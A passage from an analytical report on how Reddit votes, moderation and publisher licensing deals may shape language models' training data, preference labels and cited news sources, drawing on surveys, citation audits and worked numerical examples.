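Developers can also choose a different filter. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared the ELI5-based filter with one designed to find educational text. Of the documents that at least one filter rated highly, only 10% were rated highly by both. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an in-house classifier that was 1.35 times as compute-efficient as the ELI5-based one on general web text. If other developers make the same switch, Reddit's voters will lose much of this influence.

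### How a vote threshold can erase a minority

Vote filters are more likely to affect opinions when developers apply them directly to arguments. The Dolma collection does something like this by excluding Reddit comments with fewer than three votes.

Suppose 20 people vote on every post in a forum. Twelve hold one view and eight hold the other, and the two groups post in proportion to their numbers. Everyone upvotes their own side and downvotes the other. A majority post scores 12 − 8 = +4, and a minority post scores 8 − 12 = −4. A developer that keeps only posts scoring at least 3 will keep all the majority's posts and none of the minority's, even though the minority wrote 40% of the posts.

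Real voters are less partisan, so suppose people still upvote everything from their own side but downvote an opposing post only with probability *d*, and otherwise ignore it. Average scores are then 12 − 8*d* for majority posts and 8 − 12*d* for minority posts. Majority posts always pass the threshold, but how many minority posts pass depends heavily on *d*.

| Chance that an opponent downvotes (*d*) | Average majority score | Average minority score | Minority posts kept | Majority share of kept text |
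|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 8 | 100% | 60% |
| 25% | 10 | 5 | 95% | 61% |
| 50% | 8 | 2 | 39% | 79% |
| 75% | 6 | −1 | 1% | 99% |
| 100% | 4 | −4 | 0% | 100% |

The minority loses almost none of its posts if a quarter of its opponents downvote, but almost all of them if three-quarters do. The change is even more abrupt in a larger forum. With 200 voters in the same proportions, nearly all minority posts pass when half of the opponents downvote, and almost none pass when three-quarters do.

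If the majority's answer gets 12 votes and the minority's gets 8 in every thread, a developer that keeps only each thread's top answer will exclude all the minority's answers, even if nobody downvotes them.

Other forums can restore some of the balance. If three of four equal-sized forums split 60/40 in one direction and the fourth splits 60/40 in the other, people divide 55/45 overall. If everyone votes on party lines, the filtered text divides 75/25, so both sides survive but the larger one is overrepresented.

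Most Reddit text isn't about politics. *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)* (2021) estimated that about 13% of comments are political and about half of those appear in forums where politics makes up less than a quarter of the discussion. People who came to talk about football or cooking may be less inclined to downvote along party lines. The example could still apply to non-political disputes, such as whether to forgive a cheating partner, if a forum's users feel strongly about them.

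### Votes as preference labels

Votes can also supply the pairs of better and worse answers that developers use in post-training. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Anthropic researchers paired Reddit discussions that were identical except for the last comment, and labelled as better the one whose last comment had more upvotes. They combined these with similar pairs from Wikipedia and from Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow.

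The Stanford Human Preferences dataset made Reddit votes easy for anyone to use. It contains about 385,000 comparisons between comments from 18 forums, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) explains that the dataset treats a comment as preferred only if it was posted later and still scored higher, because older comments have had more time to collect votes. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the dataset covers only helpfulness, whereas Anthropic's own dataset of human ratings also covers harmlessness. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) used the Reddit comparisons as recently as September 2026.

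The clearest public evidence of use by a commercial developer comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. For *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the team collected 800,000 pairs each from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora and trained a separate reward model on each set. It then tested how well each one predicted which chatbot answers people prefer. The Reddit version scored 55.1, barely better than the 50 expected from guessing, while the Stack Exchange version scored 62.8. The team therefore chose Stack Exchange, trained on about 15 million pairs and added the result to its internal post-training process. It reported gains of 4% to 8% on its own tests.

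These votes may have taught the models more about good answers than about opinions. A version trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics forum did almost as well as the general one. More data helped the models spot errors and irrelevant answers, but didn't steadily improve their results on tests of subjective preference. Google and OpenAI haven't said whether they use the votes in their licensed data this way.

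When votes do reflect opinions, turning them into labels can exaggerate the majority's view. Reward models commonly assume that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))),

where *r* is the score the reward model gives an answer. Suppose the 20 voters each choose between a majority answer and a minority answer. If the developer records 20 separate choices, 60% of them favour the majority answer, and the best-fitting difference in scores is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. If it adds up the votes first and records only the winner, the majority answer wins every comparison. Training then keeps increasing the difference, because no label ever favours the minority.

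The effect on a chatbot can be large. In the earlier formula for reward training, with *β* set to 1, a reward difference of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the majority answer over the minority answer by 1.5, and a difference of 3 multiplies them by about 20. A developer could avoid this by using how much each answer won by, but it would have to decide that disagreement among voters was worth preserving.

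### What voters and moderators value

Upvotes often reward entertainment. *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (Goyal, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) examined 16,000 comments from 80 popular Reddit forums, half from 2016 and half from 2022. All scored in the top 5% of comments in their forum. GPT-4o named up to three qualities that might explain each comment's success, and the researchers grouped its answers into 64 values for 2016 and 72 for 2022. Two people checked a sample of 160 comments and found that 77% of the labels fitted.

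GPT-4o labelled 48% of the comments as relatable and 42% as humorous. Humour was among the qualities rewarded in every forum in both years, except r/legaladvice in 2022. The researchers also used software to rate comments for supportiveness, agreement and politeness. Comments with more of these traits were less likely to score highly in 76% of the forums with statistically significant results in 2016, and in 82% in 2022. A developer that treated Reddit votes as a general measure of good answers might therefore get a funnier and less polite chatbot. This could help explain why Reddit did so badly in the Qwen team's comparison.

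GPT-4o labelled 135 of the 16,000 comments as having nothing that deserved an upvote, most often because of offensive language. That is under 1%, but the sample excluded comments that moderators had removed. The study also provides little evidence about moral or political judgements, because most of its "values" are qualities of a comment, such as clarity or nostalgia.

For *What Makes Online Communities ‘Better’?*, Weld, Zhang and Althoff (2022) surveyed 2,769 people in 2,151 Reddit forums about nine values, including quality, safety, diversity and democracy (members' say in moderators' decisions). Quality of content was the most important on average, and democracy and size were among the least. Communities disagreed most about safety, which ranked first in 171 of them and last in 176.

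Moderators and other members both seem to have wanted slightly more democracy than they had, but moderators wanted a smaller increase. On a scale of desired change, moderators averaged 0.15 and other members 0.35. According to the paper's summary, moderators want their communities to be 56.7% less democratic, which sounds more drastic than these averages. The gap is a reason to doubt that moderators' decisions always represent their communities. The respondents volunteered for the survey, so they may not be typical users.

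### Disputes over what moderators leave up

Calcalist describes a report by The Free Press on abusive comments that Reddit left online, including a call for Judaism to be "wiped clean off the face of the earth". Reddit replied that the reported content did not violate its policy. The report also says the company warned or disciplined Jewish moderators for "report abuse", and a spokesman later said it no longer punishes users for this. Calcalist argues that Reddit has acted more firmly against fat-shaming and against anti-trans and anti-Muslim content than against this abuse. It infers that the longer such abuse stays up, the more likely AI models are to absorb it, but it describes no test of a model.

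One reply is that developers filter the text again. *TBDFiltering* (2026) includes instructions for a language model that scores web pages for training, which count hate speech, conspiracy theories and blatant misinformation as low quality. A filter like this would probably catch the slogans that Calcalist quotes. It might miss a calm, well-written post that treats Jews as collectively guilty, and the ELI5-based filters don't screen for hatred at all.

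Another reply is that models need examples of bad speech to recognise it. The results of Tice and colleagues give this some support, though their experiment did not involve hate speech. The argument also depends on how the developer uses the text. If an abusive comment with many upvotes becomes the preferred answer in a training pair, it trains the model to favour abuse.

A third reply is that communities have different standards, and the survey's results on safety support this. But there is some common ground on open hatred. In *Illusory interparty disagreement*, participants chose removal in 58.6% of their decisions about posts containing hate speech against Jews and 54.8% of those about posts targeting Palestinians. Democrats and Republicans had similar priorities, although opposition to removal was roughly 40% to 45%.

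If the examples are accurate, they are good evidence against Reddit's moderation but weak evidence about Gemini or ChatGPT, because explicit abuse is the text that filters and post-training are most likely to deal with. Hostile assumptions in ordinary language are more likely to get through.

Conservatives make the opposite complaint, that moderators remove too much. Tech Policy Press cites a study in *Nature* which found that Donald Trump's supporters were more likely than Joe Biden's to lose posts or accounts on major platforms, but argues that this does not prove bias, since moderators who apply the same rules to everyone will still remove more from a group that breaks them more often. Whatever the reason for the removals, a model trained on the remaining text is trained without those posts.

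Moderation is inconsistent. Baker and Kadiyala describe a study of 1.8 million Reddit comments in which moderators left up many highly offensive comments and removed many harmless ones.

### Does payment change moderation?

There is no public evidence that Reddit has changed a moderation rule because of a data licence. Advertising brings in far more money than licensing, so advertisers' wishes probably matter more. Licences could influence how Reddit handles machine-written posts and covert promotion, because both directly affect the value of the data.

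Developers pay for forum data partly because people write it. If software writes the posts, a licensee may be buying the outputs of another company's model, along with that model's opinions. This gives Reddit a reason to remove machine-written posts, but according to Huffman it relies on users' downvotes instead of a ban. A machine-written post that readers enjoy will still get a high score and pass a vote filter.

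Covert promotion becomes more profitable when chatbots read forums, because a planted recommendation can reach people who never visit the site. It also takes few votes. In the fully partisan example, seven extra upvotes would lift a minority post from −4 to the threshold of 3, and two extra downvotes would push a majority post below it. A post with no votes needs only three upvotes. The risk is greatest when only a few threads discuss a product, or when a chatbot searches for recommendations and finds the planted one.

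Companies can also hide criticism in discussions they control. Huang told Godfrey that social media managers often recommend removing comments from "haters" to create an echo chamber of positive opinion about a brand. A company that ran a forum about its own products could do this without fake accounts.

Even without data licences, Reddit has reason to fight covert promotion, because companies that can advertise for free in posts have less need to buy advertisements. Licensing payments could strengthen that incentive. But the usage-based pricing Reddit has sought might weaken it, since Reddit would earn more from any post that chatbots used often, including undetected promotion.

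Researchers could start by comparing Reddit's removals before and after the first licence in early 2024, ideally alongside those of a similar platform that sold no data. Reddit has automated more of its moderation since then, so a change in removals could have several causes.

### The unpaid work of moderators

Volunteers do much of the work that makes Reddit's text usable. Automated tools handle most removals, but people still made about 25 million in the second half of 2025, according to Reddit. At that rate, if each removal took 30 seconds, the work would take about 424,000 hours a year. At $20 an hour, it would cost $8.5 million, or 7% of what Reddit expected to earn from its long-term contracts in 2026.

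The time and wage are assumptions, and the total covers only removals. It leaves out reading posts that stay up, answering complaints, writing rules and setting up automated tools, some of which depend on access to Reddit's API. The full cost could be several times higher.

Moderators also describe feeling overworked and traumatised by offensive content, according to research cited by Weld and colleagues. *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* (Weld, Leibmann and colleagues, 2025) classified 1.89 million posts and comments in which Reddit users discussed their own forums' moderators. About 40% were negative and 9% positive. In most types of forum, a 3-percentage-point increase in removed content went with a 9-point increase in negative language about moderators. News forums were an exception, perhaps because their members want stricter control.

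Paying moderators would be fairer, but it could concentrate influence. Reddit can't easily tell thousands of volunteers which opinions to favour. If it paid them, it could set targets, give instructions and dismiss people who refused. Sharing licence income with forums on fixed terms, without making their moderators employees, might avoid some of this.

### How to tell whether a rule change altered a model

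A suitable test would need a moderation rule with a clear start date and a narrow subject. The r/LosAngeles ban on links to the Los Angeles Times is close to ideal. Researchers could watch for a similar ban and compare the affected forum with forums for other cities.

Outside researchers would have to start recording posts before a ban. Removed posts are now difficult or impossible to recover because the archive that researchers relied on closed to the public in 2023. Baker and Kadiyala have released software that records posts as they appear and later checks whether moderators removed them. Reddit limits each API user to 144,000 requests a day, while people write about 12 million posts and comments on the site daily. An outside team could therefore follow a few forums closely, but not the whole site.

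The recordings would show whether people stopped discussing the newspaper or only stopped linking to it. The team could then train two copies of a small model, one on the forum as it appeared after the ban and one with the removed posts restored. If only the copy trained without the removed posts became less likely to recommend the newspaper, removal would be the cause. Reddit's policy forbids training models on its data without permission, so the team would need the company's agreement to train them.

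Researchers would need a less direct method for commercial chatbots. They could switch off web search and ask successive versions which news sources to trust in Los Angeles and in other cities. An effect of the ban should appear only for Los Angeles and only in versions whose training data includes the period after the ban, and it should be stronger in models from developers that license Reddit's data. A change that appears only with search switched on would point to retrieval. If the moderators later lifted the ban and the answers moved back, coincidence would be a much less likely explanation.

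## Whose voices do the licensed sources carry into answers?

Moderators and voters can only select from what people write, and Reddit's users are not a cross-section of the public. In Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025), a survey of 5,022 US adults, 26% said they used the site, up from 18% in 2021. About 40% of people with at least a college degree used it, compared with 28% of those with some college education and 15% of those with a high school education or less. Men, Democrats and adults under 30 were more likely to use Reddit than women, Republicans and older adults.

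At these rates, graduates would make up about half of Reddit's American users. The estimate below assumes that 35% of adults have a degree, 27% have some college education and 38% have neither, which is roughly the real distribution.

| Education | Share of adults (assumed) | Share who use Reddit | Estimated share of Reddit's US users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 35% | 40% | 51% |
| Some college | 27% | 28% | 28% |
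| High school or less | 38% | 15% | 21% |

Other platforms attract different people. In 2025, 24% of Republicans and 19% of Democrats used X, compared with 20% of Republicans and 26% of Democrats in 2023. A developer that trains on X posts, as xAI does for Grok, therefore probably gets a different political mix from one that licenses Reddit. That mix can also reverse before a long contract ends.

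Pew counted everyone who uses Reddit, including people who only read it, but far fewer people write on it. *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (2025) found that about 10 million users commented in an average month. Roughly half of them commented only once, while the busiest 20% wrote 84% of the comments.

The survey may therefore be a poor guide to who wrote the text. Suppose graduates are 51% of commenters, but 70% of the busiest fifth, who write 84% of the comments, and 46% of the rest. Graduates would then write 0.84 × 70% + 0.16 × 46%, or about 66%, of the comments. If the busiest fifth were instead less educated than the rest, graduates' share of the comments would be smaller than their share of commenters. Most Reddit users write under pseudonyms, so a developer can't easily tell whether the busiest users are more or less educated than the others.

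Comment sections on news sites are similarly unequal. *Disproportionate Voices* (2025) attributes most of this inequality to very active commenters, above all the top 1%, rather than to occasional commenters writing unusually little.

Journalists write most of what publishers license, so the countries and languages the contracts cover matter more than who reads the publications. OpenAI's media partners include 21 groups with hundreds of publications in more than 20 languages, according to Foundation Inc's *The Complete Guide to OpenAI Partnerships*. But in OtterlyAI and PressRanger's *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026), which covers publishers licensed by any AI company, 88.7% of chatbots' citations to those publishers went to English-language publications and 73.0% to North American ones. The two firms sell monitoring and publicity tools to marketers, so the questions they track may lean towards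 English. However, the deals themselves also show "striking geographic inequities", CJR reported in October 2026, based on a tracker kept by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University.

### Whose opinions models match

If forum text strongly affected the opinions in models' answers, those opinions should be closest to those of the kinds of people who use forums. The evidence fits this prediction fairly well for age but poorly for education.

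*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) compared five models with Americans of different ages and education levels on OpinionQA, a set of questions from Pew's polls. The models' average alignment score was 85.1 out of 100 for adults under 30 and 82.7 for those 65 and over. The gap was 0.4 points for Claude 3.5 and 6.8 points for a small version of OLMo 2.

OLMo 2 is the most informative of the five because its developers are known to have used a Reddit-based filter to choose its training web pages. It scored higher for young people, which fits Reddit's users. But by education, it scored highest for people who had not finished high school (69.2) and lower for people with postgraduate degrees (64.0), the reverse of what we would expect from Reddit's membership. The researchers asked the models to state their estimates of the answers in words, so the scores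 may partly measure how well a model predicts a group's opinions rather than whether its own answers reflect them.

Reward models also favour some groups over others. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tested several on two datasets, OpinionQA and PRISM. How closely a model's opinions matched people's in general depended most on which reward model was used. But the models tended to rank the groups similarly by how well their opinions matched, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on OpinionQA, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Shared web text or similar preference data could produce this pattern.

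Some groups are hard for models to represent, whatever the source of the training text. *AlignSurvey* (2025) found that GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek-R1 were markedly worse at reproducing the attitudes of people aged 76 and over, rural residents and people with incomes under ¥50,000. If these respondents were Chinese, as the currency suggests, the makeup of Reddit's users is unlikely to be the cause, since China blocks the site. A simpler explanation is that old, rural and poor people write less online everywhere.

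The gaps between countries are consistent with this. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) compared eight models' answers with responses to the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. The models matched opinion in the United States, Canada and Chile better than in Myanmar or Egypt. Chile is Spanish-speaking, which suggests that English-language forums don't fully explain these gaps. Asking in a country's own language brought the answers closer to opinion there in more than 82% of 240 cases, so a chatbot can express different people's views depending on the language of the question.

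OpinionQA comes from a 2023 study by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, which compared models with 60 groups of Americans. They found that models with only pretraining leaned towards the views of people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while models also trained on human feedback leaned towards those of liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. The latter seem much more like Reddit's users, but the change appeared with post-training, so the people who rated the answers are a likelier cause than Reddit.

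Even if a model's views perfectly matched those of Reddit's users, that would be weak evidence of Reddit's influence, because young graduates also write blogs, software documentation and much of the rest of the web. They may do much of the rating and example-writing for AI developers too.

### Which news outlets chatbots cite

A chatbot that searches the web usually shows its sources, so its retrieval is much easier to audit than its training. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put 100 news questions to four AI tools in October and November 2025 and analysed more than 2,500 links. IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) found that ChatGPT used The Guardian, which licenses its journalism to OpenAI, in 58% of its answers. It never used the BBC, Britain's most popular and trusted news source. The Telegraph appeared in 4% of answers, GB News in 3% and The Sun in 1%.

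*AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands led by BBC* (Tobitt, 2026) gives the leading outlet's share of all links to news publishers on each tool.

| Tool | Most-cited outlet | Share of publisher links | The BBC's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The Guardian | 27% | Blocks AI crawlers and is absent |
| Gemini | The Guardian | 37% | Could opt out separately from search and is absent |
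| Google AI Overviews | BBC | 41% | Couldn't opt out without affecting its place in search |
| Perplexity | BBC | 31% | Blocks AI crawlers but appears anyway |

On average, one outlet received 34% of each tool's links to publishers. In *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms of access*, Nielsen (2026) used IPPR's data to calculate the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration that sums the squared shares of all the sources. Twenty outlets with 5% each give an index of 20 × 0.05² = 0.05, while a single outlet with 34% adds 0.34², or about 0.12, on its own. He found news in AI answers much more concentrated than news people reach in other ways.

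IPPR worries that if licensed outlets appear more prominently, small and local publishers will lose out because they are less likely to get deals. But its audit can't establish that licences make outlets more prominent. The Guardian's contract with OpenAI can't explain its share on Google's Gemini, which was higher than its share on ChatGPT. The Guardian is free to read, which may help it on both. The Sun hardly appeared, even though its owner, News Corp, received OpenAI's largest known payment to a publisher.

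Blocking could also account for much of The Guardian's lead on ChatGPT. If the BBC had taken 41% of ChatGPT's publisher links, as it did in AI Overviews, and every other outlet's share had shrunk in proportion, The Guardian's share would have been 16% instead of 27%. The Guardian would thus have gained 11 points from the BBC's absence, without any special treatment.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), which followed several models for 14 days, shows the importance of blocking even more clearly. Grok 4 cited the BBC for 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 for 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet for none. The researchers suggest that Grok's developer is more willing to collect pages from sites that object, while the other developers comply with the objections. When the other models got an answer right, most had found the information in secondary sources. Facts the BBC reported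 could therefore still reach ChatGPT's users, but another outlet would have chosen the emphasis and wording.

Blocking AI crawlers often fails to keep an outlet out of AI answers. In BuzzStream's *Do News Publishers That Block AI Crawlers Get Cited Less Often*, about 75% of the sites that block OpenAI's or Google's AI crawlers still appeared in AI citations. The Associated Press blocks every OpenAI crawler but gets 80% of its AI citations from ChatGPT, according to Goodie, another marketing firm. Its licence supplies the articles directly, so ChatGPT can use them despite the block. Crawler settings are therefore a poor guide to which outlets a chatbot can use.

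### Separating the licence from popularity

OpenAI has mostly signed prominent publishers, which chatbots might cite often even without a contract. BuzzStream's *Do AI Data Partnerships with News Platforms Influence Citations?* found that OpenAI's partners received 28.5% of ChatGPT's news citations, a larger share than they received on other platforms. But seven of the ten most-cited news sites in the whole study were OpenAI partners, and BuzzStream warns against treating the correlation as an effect of the deals.

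Canada shows how much concentration can arise without licences. *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI at a time when no Canadian news organisation had a licence like those in the United States and Britain, and the major publishers were suing instead. The researchers asked the models about 2,267 Canadian news stories with web search switched off. The models recommended a news outlet 6,845 times, and 63% of those recommendations went to CBC News, The Globe and Mail and CTV News. Le Journal de Montréal, one of Quebec's most widely read papers, got 48 mentions of any kind.

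Most of the recommendations came from Claude, which often suggested a few familiar outlets when it couldn't answer, so the figure reflects Claude's behavior more than the industry's. It also reflects training rather than retrieval. Still, a model can evidently direct people to the most prominent outlets without a licensing contract.

The best evidence that licences do matter comes from Germany. Over five weeks, researchers from the University of Hamburg and the Leibniz Institute for Media Research collected more than 24,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT's website and OpenAI's API. The Decoder reports that Welt and Bild, two conservative papers owned by OpenAI's partner Axel Springer, supplied about 13% of references on the website and 2% through the API, with Welt ranking first on the website and 61st through the API. The researchers' paper, *ChatGPT as a news recommender system*,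 says in its abstract that licensed outlets had a higher presence on the website.

The two Springer papers are equally popular whether someone uses ChatGPT through the website or the API, so popularity alone can't explain why their share is larger on the website. The website may draw more on mainstream journalism in general. Public broadcasters' share also rose, from 12.2% through the API to 34.6% on the website, which Springer's contract can't explain. But their share was 2.8 times as large on the website, while the Springer papers' share was 6.5 times as large, so a general shift toward established news leaves a factor of about 2.3 unexplained.

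Fink & Fuchs' *The New Gatekeepers* describes a separate audit in which Agora, a German think tank, gave five AI systems 675 prompts about the news and collected 4,811 citations. ChatGPT, the only one of the five whose developer has a contract with Springer, again cited Springer's Welt most often, more than the other nine sources in its top ten combined. The most-cited source was Tagesschau for Google AI Overviews and Perplexity, ZDFheute for Claude and Deutschlandfunk for Gemini, all of them public broadcasters.

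In the largest set of citations, OtterlyAI and PressRanger examined 129.3 million citations from seven AI platforms in June 2026. Publishers that had signed only with OpenAI received 112% more citations per page on ChatGPT than unlicensed publishers did. On the other platforms, the same publishers received 45% more, which presumably reflects their size, subject matter and quality. Dividing 2.12 by 1.45 roughly adjusts for this general popularity, and shows that the ratio of their citations per page to those of unlicensed publishers was 1.46 times as high on ChatGPT as on the other platforms.

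This estimate is more convincing than the headline figure of 48% for all of OpenAI's partners, because those partners had almost as large an advantage, 46%, across all seven platforms combined. Even so, OpenAI may have signed publishers whose work already suited ChatGPT. Unlicensed publishers may also be more likely to block OpenAI's crawlers, which would leave more room in ChatGPT's answers for its partners.

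Google and Perplexity showed no comparable preference for publishers they had signed. If licences automatically improved a source's position, all three companies' partners should have benefited, so the developer's design choices seem to decide whether a contract affects what people see. None of these audits compares Reddit's position on tools that license it and tools that don't, so applying the German result to forums requires some guesswork.

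A licence doesn't ensure that a chatbot credits the source correctly either. For CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the Tow Center gave eight chatbots excerpts from 200 articles by 20 publishers in February 2025 and asked them to identify the article each came from. They answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the San Francisco Chronicle, whose owner Hearst has a partnership with OpenAI. Perplexity's free version identified all ten from National Geographic, which had no deal with Perplexity and had blocked its crawler. The chatbots have changed a great deal since then, and pasting in a passage is an unusual way to use one, so these error rates aren't a reliable guide to current use.

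### What the citations are about

Licensed publishers probably influence political answers less than the attention to news deals suggests. Of the 129.3 million citations in OtterlyAI and PressRanger's data, about 1.87 million (1.4%) went to the 314 licensed publisher sites. Best-product lists, buying guides, money advice and reviews made up 58.8% of what the platforms cited from licensed publishers, while dated news articles made up 5.1%.

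Most of these citations convey judgements about which software to buy or which insurer to trust, and these have little to do with whether a chatbot leans left or right.

When people do ask about the news, favouring one outlet does not necessarily shift the overall political balance of the sources cited. The Hamburg researchers estimated the political leaning of ChatGPT's sources on a seven-point scale. Most scored between 3.89 and 3.98, close to the German population's average, even though Welt and Bild were so prominent. However, a reader may open only the first link, so the average may not reflect what they read. When the researchers asked for a wider range of sources, ChatGPT's website listed 1.9 times as many, but it also cited more partisan and propaganda sites, including one with reported links to the Russian government.

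### State media from 136 countries

Developers can usually collect state media without a licence. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* compiles 118 million state-media articles in 114 languages. Its researchers looked for the web addresses of state outlets in FineWeb, a filtered collection of Common Crawl pages that developers can use for pretraining. The outlets range from editorially independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, to government-controlled outlets, such as Russia's RT.

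The share of English-language state media pages that came from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. It jumped in 2016, when the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled, and again from late 2024, when the number from independent outlets fell several-fold. The researchers attribute that fall to publishers opting out of crawling.

The size of the rise depends partly on how outlets are labeled. The researchers applied the 2025 classification to every year, and it moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to controlled. With the 2022 labels, the share rises from 33% to 82%. State media, independent and controlled together, made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025.

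State outlets matter much more in languages with little text online. They supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in the multilingual collection. Governments controlled the outlets behind 58.5% of those pages, or about one in ten Uyghur pages overall. State media also supplied 6.4% of the Scottish Gaelic pages, but all of those came from independent broadcasters, so a high share isn't always a sign of propaganda.

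The researchers then tested whether retrieving state media changes a model's answers. They used 720 questions about which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, asked in English and in the languages of the countries that claim the territory. In one setup, the model received articles only from the country whose language the question was in, so a question about Crimea drew on Russian outlets when asked in Russian and Ukrainian outlets when asked in Ukrainian. In the other, it received articles from a pool of all the claimants' outlets.

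When the articles came from only one country, the answers moved towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest with articles from the country's English-language outlets, which mostly address foreigners. The researchers compared how often each model agreed with Wikipedia when asked in the language of the country that controls the territory and when asked in the other claimants' languages. They measured bias as the relative gap between the two rates. For Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R, the gap exceeded 100%, which implies that these models agreed with Wikipedia more than twice as often in the controlling country's language.

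Pooling the claimants' articles made the answers more consistent between languages but produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia. The researchers treat this as a loss of accuracy, but Wikipedia is a debatable standard for disputed territories, and it unfairly favors the comparison in which the models retrieved Wikipedia itself. Agreement fell in eight of the 16 combinations of model and state-media arrangement and barely changed in six.

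A chatbot that relies on one licensed newspaper for a country's news resembles the first arrangement, and one with contracts across the political range resembles the second. Newspapers rarely contradict one another as directly as Russian and Ukrainian state outlets do about Crimea, so the effect of relying on one should be weaker. The four models in the test are also old, and the experiment fixed their sources, whereas a current chatbot can search again, compare accounts or detect that all its sources come from one government. The result supports the limited conclusion that retrieved text can change what an answer says as well as add a link to it.

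### Is unlicensed text any less skewed?

Defenders of licensing can reply that without contracts developers would use whatever text remains free, and that this text is no more representative. The state-media data support this reply. In early 2024, about 40% of the English state-media pages came from independent outlets. A developer that licensed everything those outlets later withdrew would restore roughly that share, while one that relied on free pages would get a pool dominated by governments.

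Something similar may be true of forums. Reddit's users are younger and better educated than the public, but most of them don't write for a living. If a developer lost access to Reddit and similar sites, more of the pool would come from companies' own pages and professional publishers, and less from ordinary people's experience. Losing that access would not bring in the elderly and rural people whom models represent badly, because they are scarce on the rest of the web too.

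But licensing also favours sellers that are already large. OtterlyAI and PressRanger found that five media groups received 69% of citations to licensed publishers. In their sample of 16 American industries, licensed publishers received 54.7% of citations to mainstream news outlets but only 17.2% of those to specialist and trade publications. The smaller outlets still appeared, but they were not paid and had no contractual claim to appear.

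Whether licences widen the range of voices depends mostly on what the developer does after signing. If a chatbot draws equally on 20 free outlets, its concentration index is 0.05. If the developer then licenses four more and the chatbot cites all 24 equally, the index falls to 0.042. But if the chatbot gives the four licensed outlets 15% of citations each and the original 20 outlets 2% each, the index rises to 0.098, about the same as if it cited only ten outlets equally, half the original number.

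The reply is therefore right that a licence can keep a source available that would otherwise disappear, and the Associated Press is a clear example. But a licence doesn't justify putting that source ahead of others, which ChatGPT's website appears to do for Axel Springer in Germany.

### A comparison that could separate access from preference

Researchers could follow publishers and platforms as contracts begin and end. For each source, let *A*₀ and *A*₁ be its share of answers on the licensee's chatbot before and after the contract starts, and let *B*₀ and *B*₁ be its average share on chatbots whose developers have no contract with it. The effect of the licence is then

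(*A*₁ / *A*₀) ÷ (*B*₁ / *B*₀).

If a newspaper's share of answers doubles from 4% to 8% on ChatGPT but grows by a factor of 1.25 elsewhere, from 4% to 5%, the result is 2 / 1.25 = 1.6. Dividing by the change elsewhere removes the effect of any general rise in the newspaper's popularity.

Repeating the calculation for sources that stop blocking a developer's crawlers without signing a deal would help show whether licensed sources gain from access alone or also because the developer favours them. If the unlicensed sources also gained by a factor of 1.6, the licence would matter only because it gives the chatbot access. If they gained by 1.1, the developer would probably be ranking its partners higher. The questions should cover advice and products as well as news, and the sources should include Reddit.

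This needs a bigger sample than IPPR's 100 questions. To reliably detect a rise from 4% to 6% of answers, researchers would need about 1,900 answers from each chatbot before the change and another 1,900 after it. They would also have to start before anyone announces a deal, so in practice they would need to track a few hundred sources continuously.

Citation counts still wouldn't show whether a licence changes whose views an answer expresses. To test this, researchers could give one open model the same questions with three sets of documents to search: free pages only, free pages plus licensed pages, and free pages plus an equal number of extra free pages. People of different ages, education levels, countries and politics could then rate how well each answer reflected their own views, without knowing which set produced it. If retirees and people without degrees rated answers from the licensed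 set lower than answers from the other two, the contracts would be narrowing the range of voices. Higher ratings from those groups would support the publishers' case.

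## Do the deals shut other developers and the public out?

Outside researchers need forum text to run tests like these, and Reddit is closing the main ways to get it without a contract. On 13 November 2026 it ended its RSS feeds, which let software fetch a forum's newest posts without logging in. Free public access to its API ends in March 2027. Companies that already have data agreements will keep them, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026). If other platforms do the same, licensing could limit who can build a model and who can check what it was trained on.

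### How Reddit is closing its site

When Reddit announced charges for its API in 2023, Huffman said the company didn't need to give its value to "some of the largest companies in the world for free" (Fortune, 2023). The later restrictions affect much smaller users too. In July 2024, Reddit told most crawlers to stay out. It promised an exception for organisations such as the Internet Archive, a non-profit that preserves web pages, but cut off the Archive in August 2025.

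In July 2026 Reddit began requiring a login for Old Reddit, the site's older, text-heavy design. Reddit said in a post that logged-out use of that design was "a significant source of abusive scraping" (quoted in Cole K, 2026, *So Reddit has decided that plain HTML is unsafe*). The newer design stayed open to people without accounts.

In August, Reddit said it would "continue to support limited public API access". Eight weeks later, it set March 2027 as the end date for public Data API access (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027*).

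| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 31 October 2026 | Reddit stops accepting new requests for public API access |
| 13 November 2026 | RSS feeds end |
| 30 November 2026 | Registration closes for payments to developers who move their apps |
| 12 January 2027 | Reddit starts removing access from apps and users that have not registered or responded to it |
| March 2027 | Public API access ends for everyone else |

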